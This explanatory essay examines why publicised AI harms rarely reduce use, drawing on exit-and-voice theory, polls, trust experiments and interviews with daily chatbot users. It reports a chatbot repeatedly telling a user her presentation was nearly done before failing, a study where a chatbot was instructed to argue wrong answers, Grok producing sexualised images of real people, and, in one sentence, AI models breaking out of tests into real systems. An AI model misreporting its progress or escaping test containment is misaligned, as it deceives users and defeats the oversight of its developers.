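# Why visible harms from AI may fail to reduce reliance on it

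## What has to happen before a harm makes people use a technology less?

People often keep using a technology after its harms become clear. Millions kept smoking after doctors linked cigarettes to cancer, and road deaths haven't stopped people from driving. Similarly, the use of chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems has grown while public concern about them has stayed high. This matters because companies and governments often rely on users to get faulty products fixed, by complaining or by leaving, and that only works if harm changes what users do.

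Sometimes a harm barely changes how much a person uses a technology. Rhonda (a pseudonym), an American business owner in her thirties, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors on a short deadline. The chatbot agreed and told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. "I just cannot do this with you right now," she wrote to it, but she kept using it. Rhonda was one of 51 daily chatbot users whom Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. She told the researchers that one error mattered less than everything she had gained from the chatbot. By her account, it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and get out of a religious cult.

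### Reliance and trust

The failed presentation was a *salient harm*, meaning a harm that users have suffered, seen or been told about, and can connect to the product. It did not end Rhonda's *reliance* on the chatbot, meaning how much she used it and acted on what it gave her. Reliance comes in degrees. She might have kept the chatbot but stopped giving it work with a deadline, or asked to see slides instead of trusting its messages that they were coming. Either change would have reduced her reliance without showing up in a count of active users.

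A harm may lower people's trust in a technology without making them use it less. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. It defines trust as, roughly, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust influences whether people intend to rely on the machine, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

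People also rely on things they do not trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on AI because they want to save time or reduce their workload. Sal, a medical student in the same study as Rhonda, asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. This did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A poll showing that trust in AI is falling is therefore weak evidence that people are about to use it less.

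Less reliance is not always an improvement. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, but people can also make the opposite mistake of refusing a tool that would have helped them.

### Exit and voice

Users who react to a harm can leave or complain, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called *exit* and *voice* in a 1970 book on declining firms, organisations and states. Customers who exit buy elsewhere or stop buying, which puts pressure on the producer by reducing its revenue. Those who use voice stay and tell managers what went wrong. If enough of them complain, ignoring the fault may become more trouble than fixing it.

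Exit, when customers leave a poor service, can fail to make the service improve and can even remove pressure on it. Hirschman arrived at this idea while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways had done so poorly against trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the businesses with cargo to ship were the customers most likely to complain, and they quickly moved to trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the managers had little reason to mind losing their business, and the customers who might have complained had gone.

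Hirschman (1980), in a follow-up article also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, concluded that he had made too timid a case for voice. He expected buyers to go elsewhere if a firm's food tasted worse or its cars were ugly, but to protest if the food was a health hazard or the cars were unsafe. Safety is a public concern, he reasoned, and people sometimes find it rewarding to fight for a public cause, whereas ordinary complaining is a chore. Voice also conveys far more detail than what he called "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". If he was right, complaints are the first place to look for the public's reaction to a dangerous product, ahead of sales figures.

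Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021), in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, analysed 4 million tweets to or about US airlines and found that voice increased when quality got worse, especially for airlines with a large share of the flights in a market, where passengers presumably had fewer alternatives. In the working-paper version, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) also reported that airlines were more likely to answer tweets from customers in such markets. But an airline can answer tweets without making its flights more punctual, and a discussant of the study at the FTC (2016), the American competition and consumer regulator, asked whether voice did anything to discipline firms. Late flights are also an easy case, because every passenger notices a delay and knows which airline to blame. Many of the harms a chatbot might do are harder to notice or to trace to the chatbot.

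Exit and voice both reach a producer as *user feedback*, which includes ratings, complaints, choices between two answers, and behaviour such as whether users return. Feedback becomes a *correction signal* only when it leads the producer to find a harm and reduce it, and many things can prevent that.

### From a harm to a better product

For users to correct a product by leaving it, they have to notice the harm, blame the product for it, expect it to happen to them, decide that it outweighs the benefit, and be able to stop using the product. The producer then has to notice the drop in use and identify the cause correctly. If any of these seven conditions isn't met, the correction fails. In an invented example where each condition is met four times in five, independently of the others, all seven are met for only about one harm in five.

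The sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described a similar sequence in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. An injury becomes a dispute through stages they called naming, blaming and claiming, and they argued that most injuries drop out early. Their example of naming is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation claims only when they began to see their breathlessness as a problem. A chatbot's errors can be hard to notice for a different reason: they look like correct answers. Dagmar, a German lawyer whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed, said that AI systems presented wrong results so believably that she found it hard to tell whether they were right.

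Someone who does notice a harm may blame the wrong party. Lila, another American in the study, kept getting stuck revising her work emails over and over with ChatGPT, then berated herself for wasting time. That reaction would not push her towards a different product.

A harm also has to change what the user expects. If it happened to her, she must think it likely to happen again. If it happened to a stranger, she must think it could happen to her, but she may decide instead that the stranger was careless. Sal's expectations probably did not change, because he had assumed from the start that the chatbot would get things wrong ("It isn't supposed to be reliable").

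Whether a harm drives users away also depends on what they would lose by leaving, which could be time, money, skill, data or relationships. This loss is called the *switching cost*. Hirschman at first assumed that customers lost nothing by leaving unless they felt some loyalty, but he later retracted this. A firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier what it needs must do so again if it changes suppliers. Someone who has spent a year telling a chatbot about her work and family is in much the same position.

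Even when users leave, the producer may not notice. Teddy, a salesman in the study, normally used ChatGPT, but when it got stuck on a task he switched to DeepSeek, a rival, which solved it at once. This was a small, temporary form of what Hirschman called exit. He described how, when dissatisfied customers move back and forth between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none of them learns that anybody is unhappy.

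A producer that does see a drop still has to explain it. Users may have left because of the harm, a price rise, or the end of the school term. In some trades, the producer may not know what a good product would be. Hirschman's example was day care for small children. Demand for it grew before anyone knew how to meet it, and both parents and providers were unsure what they wanted. Emotional support and relationship advice from a chatbot seem similar because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, these uses have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. A developer might read a detailed complaint about such advice and still not know whether the model had done harm. This difficulty can grow when the developer trains the model on what users reward.

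Voice avoids part of this chain, because a person can complain without having an alternative to switch to. But people often don't complain, and many complaints fail. Best and Andreasen, in *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, surveyed buyers in 1975 and found that they complained about roughly a third of the problems they noticed. Somewhat more than half of those complaints ended satisfactorily, so complaining resolved fewer than one in five of the noticed problems. A critique, *Complaint as a Problem Solving Mechanism* (1978), objected that the interviewers came from an activist consumer group and that their probing had magnified very minor defects. If so, the survey counted many problems that were hardly worth a complaint, and the rate for serious harms could well be higher.

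Felstiner and colleagues observed that people often voice a grievance to those close to them and never to the party they hold responsible. Chatbots complicate this because users can complain to the chatbot itself. Rhonda did so, as did Sal, who demanded to know how it would avoid misleading him again and got a fire emoji in reply. Such a complaint may end up in the company's records, but staff may not recognise it as a complaint.

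### When leaving is worth it

A simple rule puts the user's side of the chain in one line. A user stays with a product while

B − pL ≥ A − S

B is the benefit the user sees in the product, p is the user's estimate of the chance of harm, and L is the size of the loss if the harm occurs. A is the value of the best alternative, which might be a rival product, another person's help or doing the job oneself. S is the switching cost, spread over the period for which the user is comparing the two. The left side is the value of staying with the product, and the right side is the value of leaving. Noticing a harm and blaming the product for it affect p, because a user who never connects the harm to the product has no reason to raise her estimate of the risk.

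Suppose B = 100, L = 200, A = 60 and S = 20. Leaving is worth 60 − 20 = 40. Staying is worth 100 − 200p, which falls below 40 only when p, the chance of harm, exceeds 0.30. If p doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 and the user knows it, the value of staying drops from 90 to 80. That is still twice the value of leaving, so the user stays.

The result depends heavily on the alternative. Rearranging the rule shows that a user leaves once p is greater than (B − A + S)/L. If a better rival raises A to 85 and the switching cost S is zero, the threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.075. The same harm, with the same doubling of the risk, is then enough to make the user leave.

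Ibrahim and colleagues cite more careful models of this kind, in which reliance depends on how often people think the model is right, how often they think they would be right without it, and what is at stake. A person's view of her own ability belongs in A, since doing without the product is one of her alternatives. Lila believed that whatever ChatGPT wrote was much better than anything she could write, which gave her one more reason to keep using it. A can also shrink because everyone else uses the product, sometimes so much that people keep using something they would prefer nobody used. Teddy told the researchers his own version of the rule, which was that if the chance of error was small and a mistake would do little damage, "it's worth the risk".

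The rule is a simplification, because it treats staying as all or nothing and few users estimate p as a number. It works better when applied to each task separately. L is far larger for a court filing than for a dinner recipe, so a user who has become warier may stop using the AI for filings but still use it for recipes. The developer would then see somewhat less activity from a customer who hasn't left.

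Suppose the first set of numbers applies to 1,000 such users. When the chance of harm doubles, each user's expected loss rises from 10 to 20, and their combined expected loss rises from 10,000 to 20,000. None of them leaves, so the developer sees no change in its retention figures.

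## Has AI use fallen after widely reported harms?

AI use as a whole has kept growing. In nearly every survey that has measured it more than once, the later figure is higher, and concern about AI has often risen over the same period. There is much less data on use of the individual products behind the best-known harms. In those cases, the clearest changes in behaviour came from companies, courts and regulators.

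### More users and more worry

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. The questions about use differed slightly between the two years. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which would include anyone who had tried one once and stopped. The 2026 figure counts people who say they ever use one, so it may leave out some who quit. If so, actual use grew by more than the 16-point difference between the two figures.

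Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults by telephone in March 2026 about their use and opinions of AI, having asked about both a year earlier (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%. Trust barely changed, with about three-quarters saying they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever.

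Other repeated surveys also show growth. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos on people who use AI at least six days a week. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) tracks weekly chatbot use, and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers daily use in personal life. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives figures for nine countries from the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports results from the health research organisation KFF, and Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports results from Gallup.

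| Source | Who was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Newsday (Gallup) | US employees using AI at work | 21% (mid-2023) | 50% (February 2026) |
| ABC News (KFF) | Americans using AI for health information at least monthly | 17% (2024) | 29% (2026) |
| NORC | US adults using AI daily in personal life | 14% (April 2025) | 21% (November 2025) |
| Abu-Fadel (Reuters Institute) | People in nine countries using generative AI for information in the past week | 24% (2025) | 38% (2026) |
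| SSRS | US adults using a chatbot weekly | 52% (February 2026) | 65% (May 2026) |
| Edelman (Epoch AI/Ipsos) | US adults using AI at least six days a week | 8% (March 2026) | 19% (August 2026) |

The jump in near-daily use is the most striking of these, and it is too big to be sampling error, given that the March poll had 2,021 respondents and the August poll had 1,747 adults. Ipsos (2026) interviewed people for the August poll between July 10 and 19, so the rise may have taken closer to four months than six.

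Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* (2026) found that just under six in ten people familiar with AI tools used chatbot-like tools frequently, virtually unchanged since November 2025. But the question went only to people who had said they were familiar with AI tools. If more people become familiar with the tools and the newcomers use them less often than existing users, the percentage can stay flat while the number of frequent users rises.

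Measured attitudes also depend on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys based on random samples. When Pew offered a middle answer in June 2026, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and 34% chose good. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of negative to positive views rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026.

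Many people dislike AI yet are using it more, partly because much of their worry is about other people. Among all US adults in the Pew survey, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those with a job were concerned about losing their own. A worker who thinks AI is bad for the country but good for her has no selfish reason to stop using it. In the rule from the previous section, L covers only her own loss.

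This can't be the whole answer, since most of Quinnipiac's respondents also expected harm in their day-to-day lives. Some users describe harm they have already felt. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national survey from May 2026 in which 39% of people who used AI language models said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Both figures cover only current users. They exclude anyone who felt manipulated and quit, so the 22% doesn't show how often such an experience drives people away.

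Some of the concern has become what Hirschman called voice, though it is aimed at governments. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community.

### Cutting back without quitting

British surveys show the same mixture of use and worry. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. An earlier YouGov survey, in December 2025, found that 34% of UK adults used AI frequently and 37% never did, while 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. "Frequently" and "every week" are different measures, so the two results do not show a rise from 34% to 50%.

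National averages don't show whether the people who worry about AI are also the people who use it. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* reports that, of the 38% of adults who were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI, 68% used it at least occasionally and 21% used it every day. That 68% is about the same as the share of Britons overall who use AI, so worry about dependence doesn't seem to keep many people from using it.

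Widely reported harms may change how much people use AI even if they don't stop using it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), based on a survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026, found that 42% deliberately limited their use. The most commonly chosen reason was privacy and security (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already did (22%). Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older generations both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

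This is the best evidence here that concern reduces reliance, and a count of weekly users would not show it. But the survey has weaknesses as evidence about harm. People who say they limit their use may be comparing it with how much they imagine they could use AI, and may still be using it more than last year. Also, a preference for familiar ways of working isn't a reaction to harm.

Reports of harm may also have put some people off ever starting to use AI, and a company's figures for lost customers don't include them. For the Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked Americans who don't use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited data privacy or accuracy.

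### Four publicised harms

In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Both cases were widely covered. Earlier in 2025, before the Raine lawsuit, 34% of US adults told Pew they had used ChatGPT. In February 2026, 44% said they used it, though Pew had again changed the question. The lawsuit may have changed people's opinion of OpenAI, but it did not stop ChatGPT from gaining users.

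That comparison is weak evidence about the kind of use at issue in the lawsuits. In the 2026 survey, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. If a quarter of the people who used ChatGPT for emotional support had stopped doing so after reading about Adam Raine, but still used it for recipes and work emails, the 44% would be the same.

The surveys are even less useful for Character.AI. Pew found that 3% of adults used it, and Ipsos (2026) found in March 2026 that 1% had used it in the past week. Neither figure can be compared with an earlier one. At 1%, a national survey of 2,000 people would include only about 20 weekly users, too few to detect anything but a very large fall in use. These surveys also exclude everyone under 18, the age group at the centre of both lawsuits.

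The companies did change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters that November. If teenagers now use Character.AI less, that is at least partly because of this restriction, so a fall in its traffic would not show that users had reacted to the harm.

**Invented court cases.** In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The story became a standard warning about chatbots, and some judges began requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI or confirm that they had checked its output. Lawyers and people representing themselves have kept filing invented citations. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed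 hundreds of court decisions dealing with them.

The Gallup series in the table begins in mid-2023, about when the judge imposed the fine. Over the next two and a half years, the share of US employees using AI at work more than doubled. Gallup's figure covers all occupations, so lawyers might have behaved differently, but the stream of new cases shows that the profession did not stop using AI after one notorious example.

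The database's count could rise even if lawyers had learned to be more careful. It includes only errors that a court noticed, and the number of filings that people prepare with AI is unknown. If lawyers used AI for 10,000 filings one year and 40,000 the next, and checking cut the share with invented citations from 2% to 1%, the number of bad filings would still double, from 200 to 400. Judges and opposing lawyers who have learned to look for invented cases will also find more of them.

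Unlike most people who use AI, lawyers can be fined for submitting its errors to a court. A fined lawyer has good reason to check the next brief, but the next case usually involves a different lawyer, who may have read about *Mata* and thought the people involved were fools.

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

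In February, Pew found that 8% of US adults used Grok, and in early March Ipsos found that 5% had used it in the past week. Both surveys came after the scandal, and neither pollster had published a comparable figure from before it. The surveys therefore show that Grok still had millions of American users, but not whether that number had risen or fallen.

There is also little reason to expect the people who made the images to stop using Grok. It gave them what they asked for, and the harm fell on the women and children in the pictures, many of whom may never have used Grok. Victims who don't use it can't respond by stopping. They can complain, sue or ask a regulator to act, and in this case the company's restrictions came after pressure from governments.

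In 2026, several AI models broke out of tests and entered real computer systems. The people running those systems had not chosen to use the models, and someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday was not harmed and could not prevent a repeat. Only the developers and testers who set up the tests could correct the problem. If alarmed customers did cut back, Epoch AI's surveys are poorly suited to detecting it. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the October survey replaced "past week" with "past 7 days" and ended the scale at "5 or more days", so no October figure is directly comparable with the 19% who used AI on at least six days.

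### Why rising totals can hide a reaction

A total can rise while many people leave. SSRS found that weekly chatbot use among US adults went from 52% to 65% in three months. If x is the share of adults who stopped using chatbots weekly and y is the share who started, then

52 − x + y = 65

The simplest explanation for the 13-point rise in weekly AI use between February and May is that 13% of adults started and nobody stopped. But 48% of adults were not weekly users in February. If all of them had started by May, 35% of adults would have to have stopped, which is two-thirds of February's weekly users. That is implausible, but the totals alone cannot rule it out, or a more believable version in which 5% stopped and 18% started. Pollsters would have to question the same people twice to find out.

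Even a survey that followed the same people would face a harder problem, because nobody observes how much they would have used AI without the harm. A scandal's effect is the difference between that level and actual use. If 65% of adults would have used chatbots weekly in May without the year's bad news, the news had no effect. If 72% would have, the news kept about one adult in fourteen away, but the published 65% would look just as high.

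Too much else changed at the same time to guess how reported harms affected AI use. Models improved, which made them more useful and may have reduced some of the errors that had put people off. Companies also built AI into products that people already used, and use that people did not choose is a poor measure of what they think of the risks. Pew found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% used chatbots. In the King's College London survey, 70% of respondents said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

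One way to estimate a scandal's effect on use is to compare the product involved with rivals that have had no scandal. If Grok had grown more slowly than other chatbots after January 2026, the scandal over its images would be a plausible cause. But the result depends on which rival is chosen. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reported that between February and May, weekly use of Google's Gemini rose 13 percentage points, from 25% to 38%, while Anthropic's Claude gained 5 points and Microsoft's Copilot gained 3. If a chatbot gained 3 points after a scandal, a comparison with Gemini would suggest serious damage, while a comparison with Copilot would suggest none.

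## Do people rely less on an AI that has failed them?

In experiments, people usually rely less on an AI after seeing it make mistakes. But in interviews with people who use chatbots every day, many said they carried on as before, even after failures that had caused them real trouble.

### Watching a machine make mistakes

The best-known experiments on this question predate today's chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people would give up on a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In the first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer predicting how successful real applicants would be. One group saw how the model had done on 15 applicants, another made its own predictions and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more applicants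 would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Of the participants who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better than the human, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing a human's mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. The researchers called this reluctance to use the model *algorithm aversion*.

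Some people still relied on a model after seeing it make errors. In the largest experiment, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Among those who thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. People who had seen no results guessed that the model would get the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got six.

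People who stopped using the model made a mistake, because in the first experiment its predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. A company that lost customers this way would be wrong to conclude that its product was worse than what they went back to.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Since the bid did not set the price, people had no reason to bid less than the chance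 was worth to them.

People bid less the more errors they had seen. The table compares their bids with the average winnings they could have expected if the tool had kept failing at the same rate. This comparison is not in the study. The expected winnings are $0.50 multiplied by the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Expected winnings | Mean bid | Bid as a share of expected winnings |
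|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 84% |

Expected winnings fall by 44% from the top row to the bottom row, and bids fall by 22%. Reliance therefore fell only half as much, proportionally, as expected winnings.

This does not show that people trusted the tool too much. Every group bid less than its expected winnings, perhaps because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted they could, or because they disliked the gamble. Ten attempts are also a small sample, and a sensible person would combine them with what she already believed. Suppose she had arrived thinking that such tools fail 30% of the time, and held that belief as firmly as if she had already watched ten attempts. Seeing one failure in ten would lower her estimate to 20%, and seeing five would raise it to 40%. Her expected winnings would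 be $0.40 in the first case and $0.30 in the second, a fall of 25%, which is close to the fall in the bids.

The experiment is also a mild test of how people react to harm, because participants watched the tool fail a hypothetical user and had no history with it. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, but the difference in bids ($0.23 against $0.25) was small enough to be due to chance.

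Other evidence suggests that the kind of mistake does matter. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied reactions to an AI that gave parenting advice. Unhelpful answers that were less like what a person might have said significantly reduced trust and future engagement, even though they were no less informative than the other unhelpful answers. If users generally react this way, strange mistakes will reduce reliance more than plausible ones, even though plausible mistakes may do more damage because people act on them.

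### Errors that nobody points out

Participants in the diagram experiment could see which attempts had failed. But people usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not be able to tell when the chatbot is wrong.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. The researchers told a random selection of students the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against an answer the student had got right and felt very sure of.

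Students became much warier of a chatbot that had been consistently wrong, but only if they had been told the correct answers along the way. Students who had been told gave in to the chatbot 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Among those who had not been told, the chatbot persuaded 48% after four wrong answers and 38% after four right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

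Some students suspected the chatbot was wrong but followed it anyway. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on the final question, which they were unsure about, the two chatbots persuaded them about equally often (89% and 90% of the time). Students who got feedback and had just seen the chatbot fail four times out of four still accepted its answer to a question they were unsure about 61% of the time.

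People relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and to trust it more as it proved itself. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the AI advisers more. This contrasts with the 2015 result, in which people judged a machine more harshly than a person for its errors. A chatbot, unlike a statistical model, can argue for its answer. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a one-line message giving the chatbot's answer, the share of people persuaded fell from 42% to 17%.

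The setting was artificial because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong and instructed the model to mislead, which made it far less accurate than any chatbot on sale. But errors may be harder to detect in real life. A chatbot that is usually right gives users less reason to check, and someone who takes its career advice may wait years for a bad result and still not know whether the advice caused it. Undetected errors may be one reason national surveys show AI use still growing.

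### Daily users who stayed

Beacock and colleagues studied people who knew that their chatbots had failed. The 51 participants, in the United States, Germany and Singapore, recorded video diaries about their use of AI and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Among those who felt that AI had made them more capable, even consequential failures did not significantly change how they used it. Rhonda, whose chatbot had failed to produce her investor presentation, felt that AI had taken her from fulfilling "60 percent" of her potential to more than 80.

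People with unstable lives tended to gain the most. Angela, an American with several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She used her chatbot as a nutritionist, an adviser and a "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her to leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a strong network of friends, mainly used AI for information and for chores such as proofreading emails.

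Angela had no good alternative to the chatbot, because the people who might have supported her had gone. If her case is typical, people who take a chatbot's advice on the most serious matters may also be among the least likely to stop using it when the advice is bad. The study can't confirm this, because it did not compare how people in stable and unstable circumstances reacted to the same failure.

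Participants with little confidence in their own judgement, such as Lila, who kept getting stuck on her emails, tended to blame themselves when a chatbot performed poorly. More confident participants, such as Teddy, the salesman who switched to DeepSeek, were generally quicker to drop a conversation that was going badly. Self-confidence may therefore affect whether people blame the product for a failure at all.

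This study is weak evidence that failures don't drive people away, because it recruited people who used a chatbot every day. If a chatbot badly fails 100 people and 40 of them quit, a researcher who recruits only from the remaining 60 will find that nobody left. The interviews show how some people justify staying, but not how common staying is. They also rely largely on participants' own accounts, so they could miss someone who had stopped using the chatbot for a certain kind of work without thinking of it as a change.

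Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers, and an AI company has an interest in finding that customers forgive errors. But 40 of the 51 participants mainly used ChatGPT, a competitor's product, and the paper warns that some of the gains people described may be illusory. The interviews also took place in 2025, when participants mostly used chatbots that gave them text. They might be less forgiving of an AI agent that sent the wrong email to a client or deleted their files.

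*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a broader survey, found much the same thing. It questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about *hallucinations*, a chatbot's false but plausible statements. Only about a third used chatbots daily. Hallucinations had not changed the trust of 49% of users, while 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Yet the researchers mention only two people who had cut back on using AI as a supporting tool, though others described going back to Google for facts. One participant said hallucinations had made them "a bit suspicious" but that they used ChatGPT as much as ever.

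These figures have flaws of their own. People who had cut back may not have thought to mention it. Some of those who lost trust did so during the survey itself, when they saw its example of a hallucination. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered about giving it up altogether. The researchers did not follow participants over time, so they could not report whether that person stopped.

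Many users dealt with the risk by checking the chatbot's answers. In the same survey, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% that they did so in some situations, and 11% that they never did. A quarter of participants said their decision depended on what might happen if the answer was wrong. One trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" and 70–80% if the answer had to be correct. It is less clear how much people actually check, since some who said they verified everything also admitted to accepting AI summaries without question.

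### Getting trust back

Trust can recover after an error, and what the machine does next affects that recovery. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examined how people responded to chatbots that apologised for different kinds of error. After a hallucination, about 18% of comments expressed distrust, 20% made future trust depend on how the AI performed, and another 20% accepted that AI makes mistakes. Only 15% expected to change how they used AI, and people who expect to change may not do so. People took biased answers more lightly, with 40% of comments calling the error minor. That may be because a biased answer often harms someone other than the user.

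A chatbot that admits its own mistake seems to lose less credibility than one that somebody else corrects. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, a 2026 study of social chatbots, found that self-correction was the only method that corrected the error without hurting the chatbot's credibility. Participants took the admission as a sign of honesty and saw the error as a good-faith mistake. Some still trusted the chatbot less than they had before the error.

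Trust can also recover without an explanation, though more slowly. In an experiment reported in *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust in a robot dropped sharply after the robot did something to break it, then rose again over the rest of the session. By the end, people who got an explanation from the robot gave it an average trust score of 7.89, nearly as high as before, compared with 6.21 among those who got none.

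These studies measure trust, so they don't show whether an apology keeps people using a product. If it does, safety could improve or worsen. A chatbot that points out its own errors tells users about mistakes they might never have found themselves. But a good apology means each error costs the company less, because fewer customers leave over it.

### Why experiments and interviews disagree

Rhonda's behaviour is compatible with the falling bids in the diagram experiment. Those bids measured how much people would pay for help with one kind of task, whereas the interviewers asked about a tool that people used for dozens of purposes. Rhonda might have bid very little for help with a second investor presentation and still have asked the chatbot for health advice that evening.

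A long record also makes each new failure less informative. Suppose one user has seen a chatbot fail at 2 tasks out of 10, and another has seen it fail at 200 out of 1,000. Both would estimate its failure rate at 20%. After one more failure, the newcomer's estimate rises to 27%, while the experienced user's stays at about 20%. The experienced user can therefore discount the failure without being loyal or in denial. But this reasoning works only if the old tasks resemble the new one. Rhonda could have received good personal advice from a chatbot for years and still learned almost nothing about whether it could make slides.

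Higher stakes can't explain why the interviewees kept using AI. People have more reason to react to a ruined presentation than to the loss of a few cents, and users in the German and Swiss survey took more care when more depended on the answer. Unlike the people in the experiments, Rhonda believed AI had already done a lot for her, whereas the diagram tool had never done anything for the people bidding on it.

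People in the experiments could also stop relying on the AI more easily than Angela could. Those who rejected the statistical model could use their own judgement instead, without penalty, and those who bid low for the diagram tool kept their money. Angela would have had to find another adviser.

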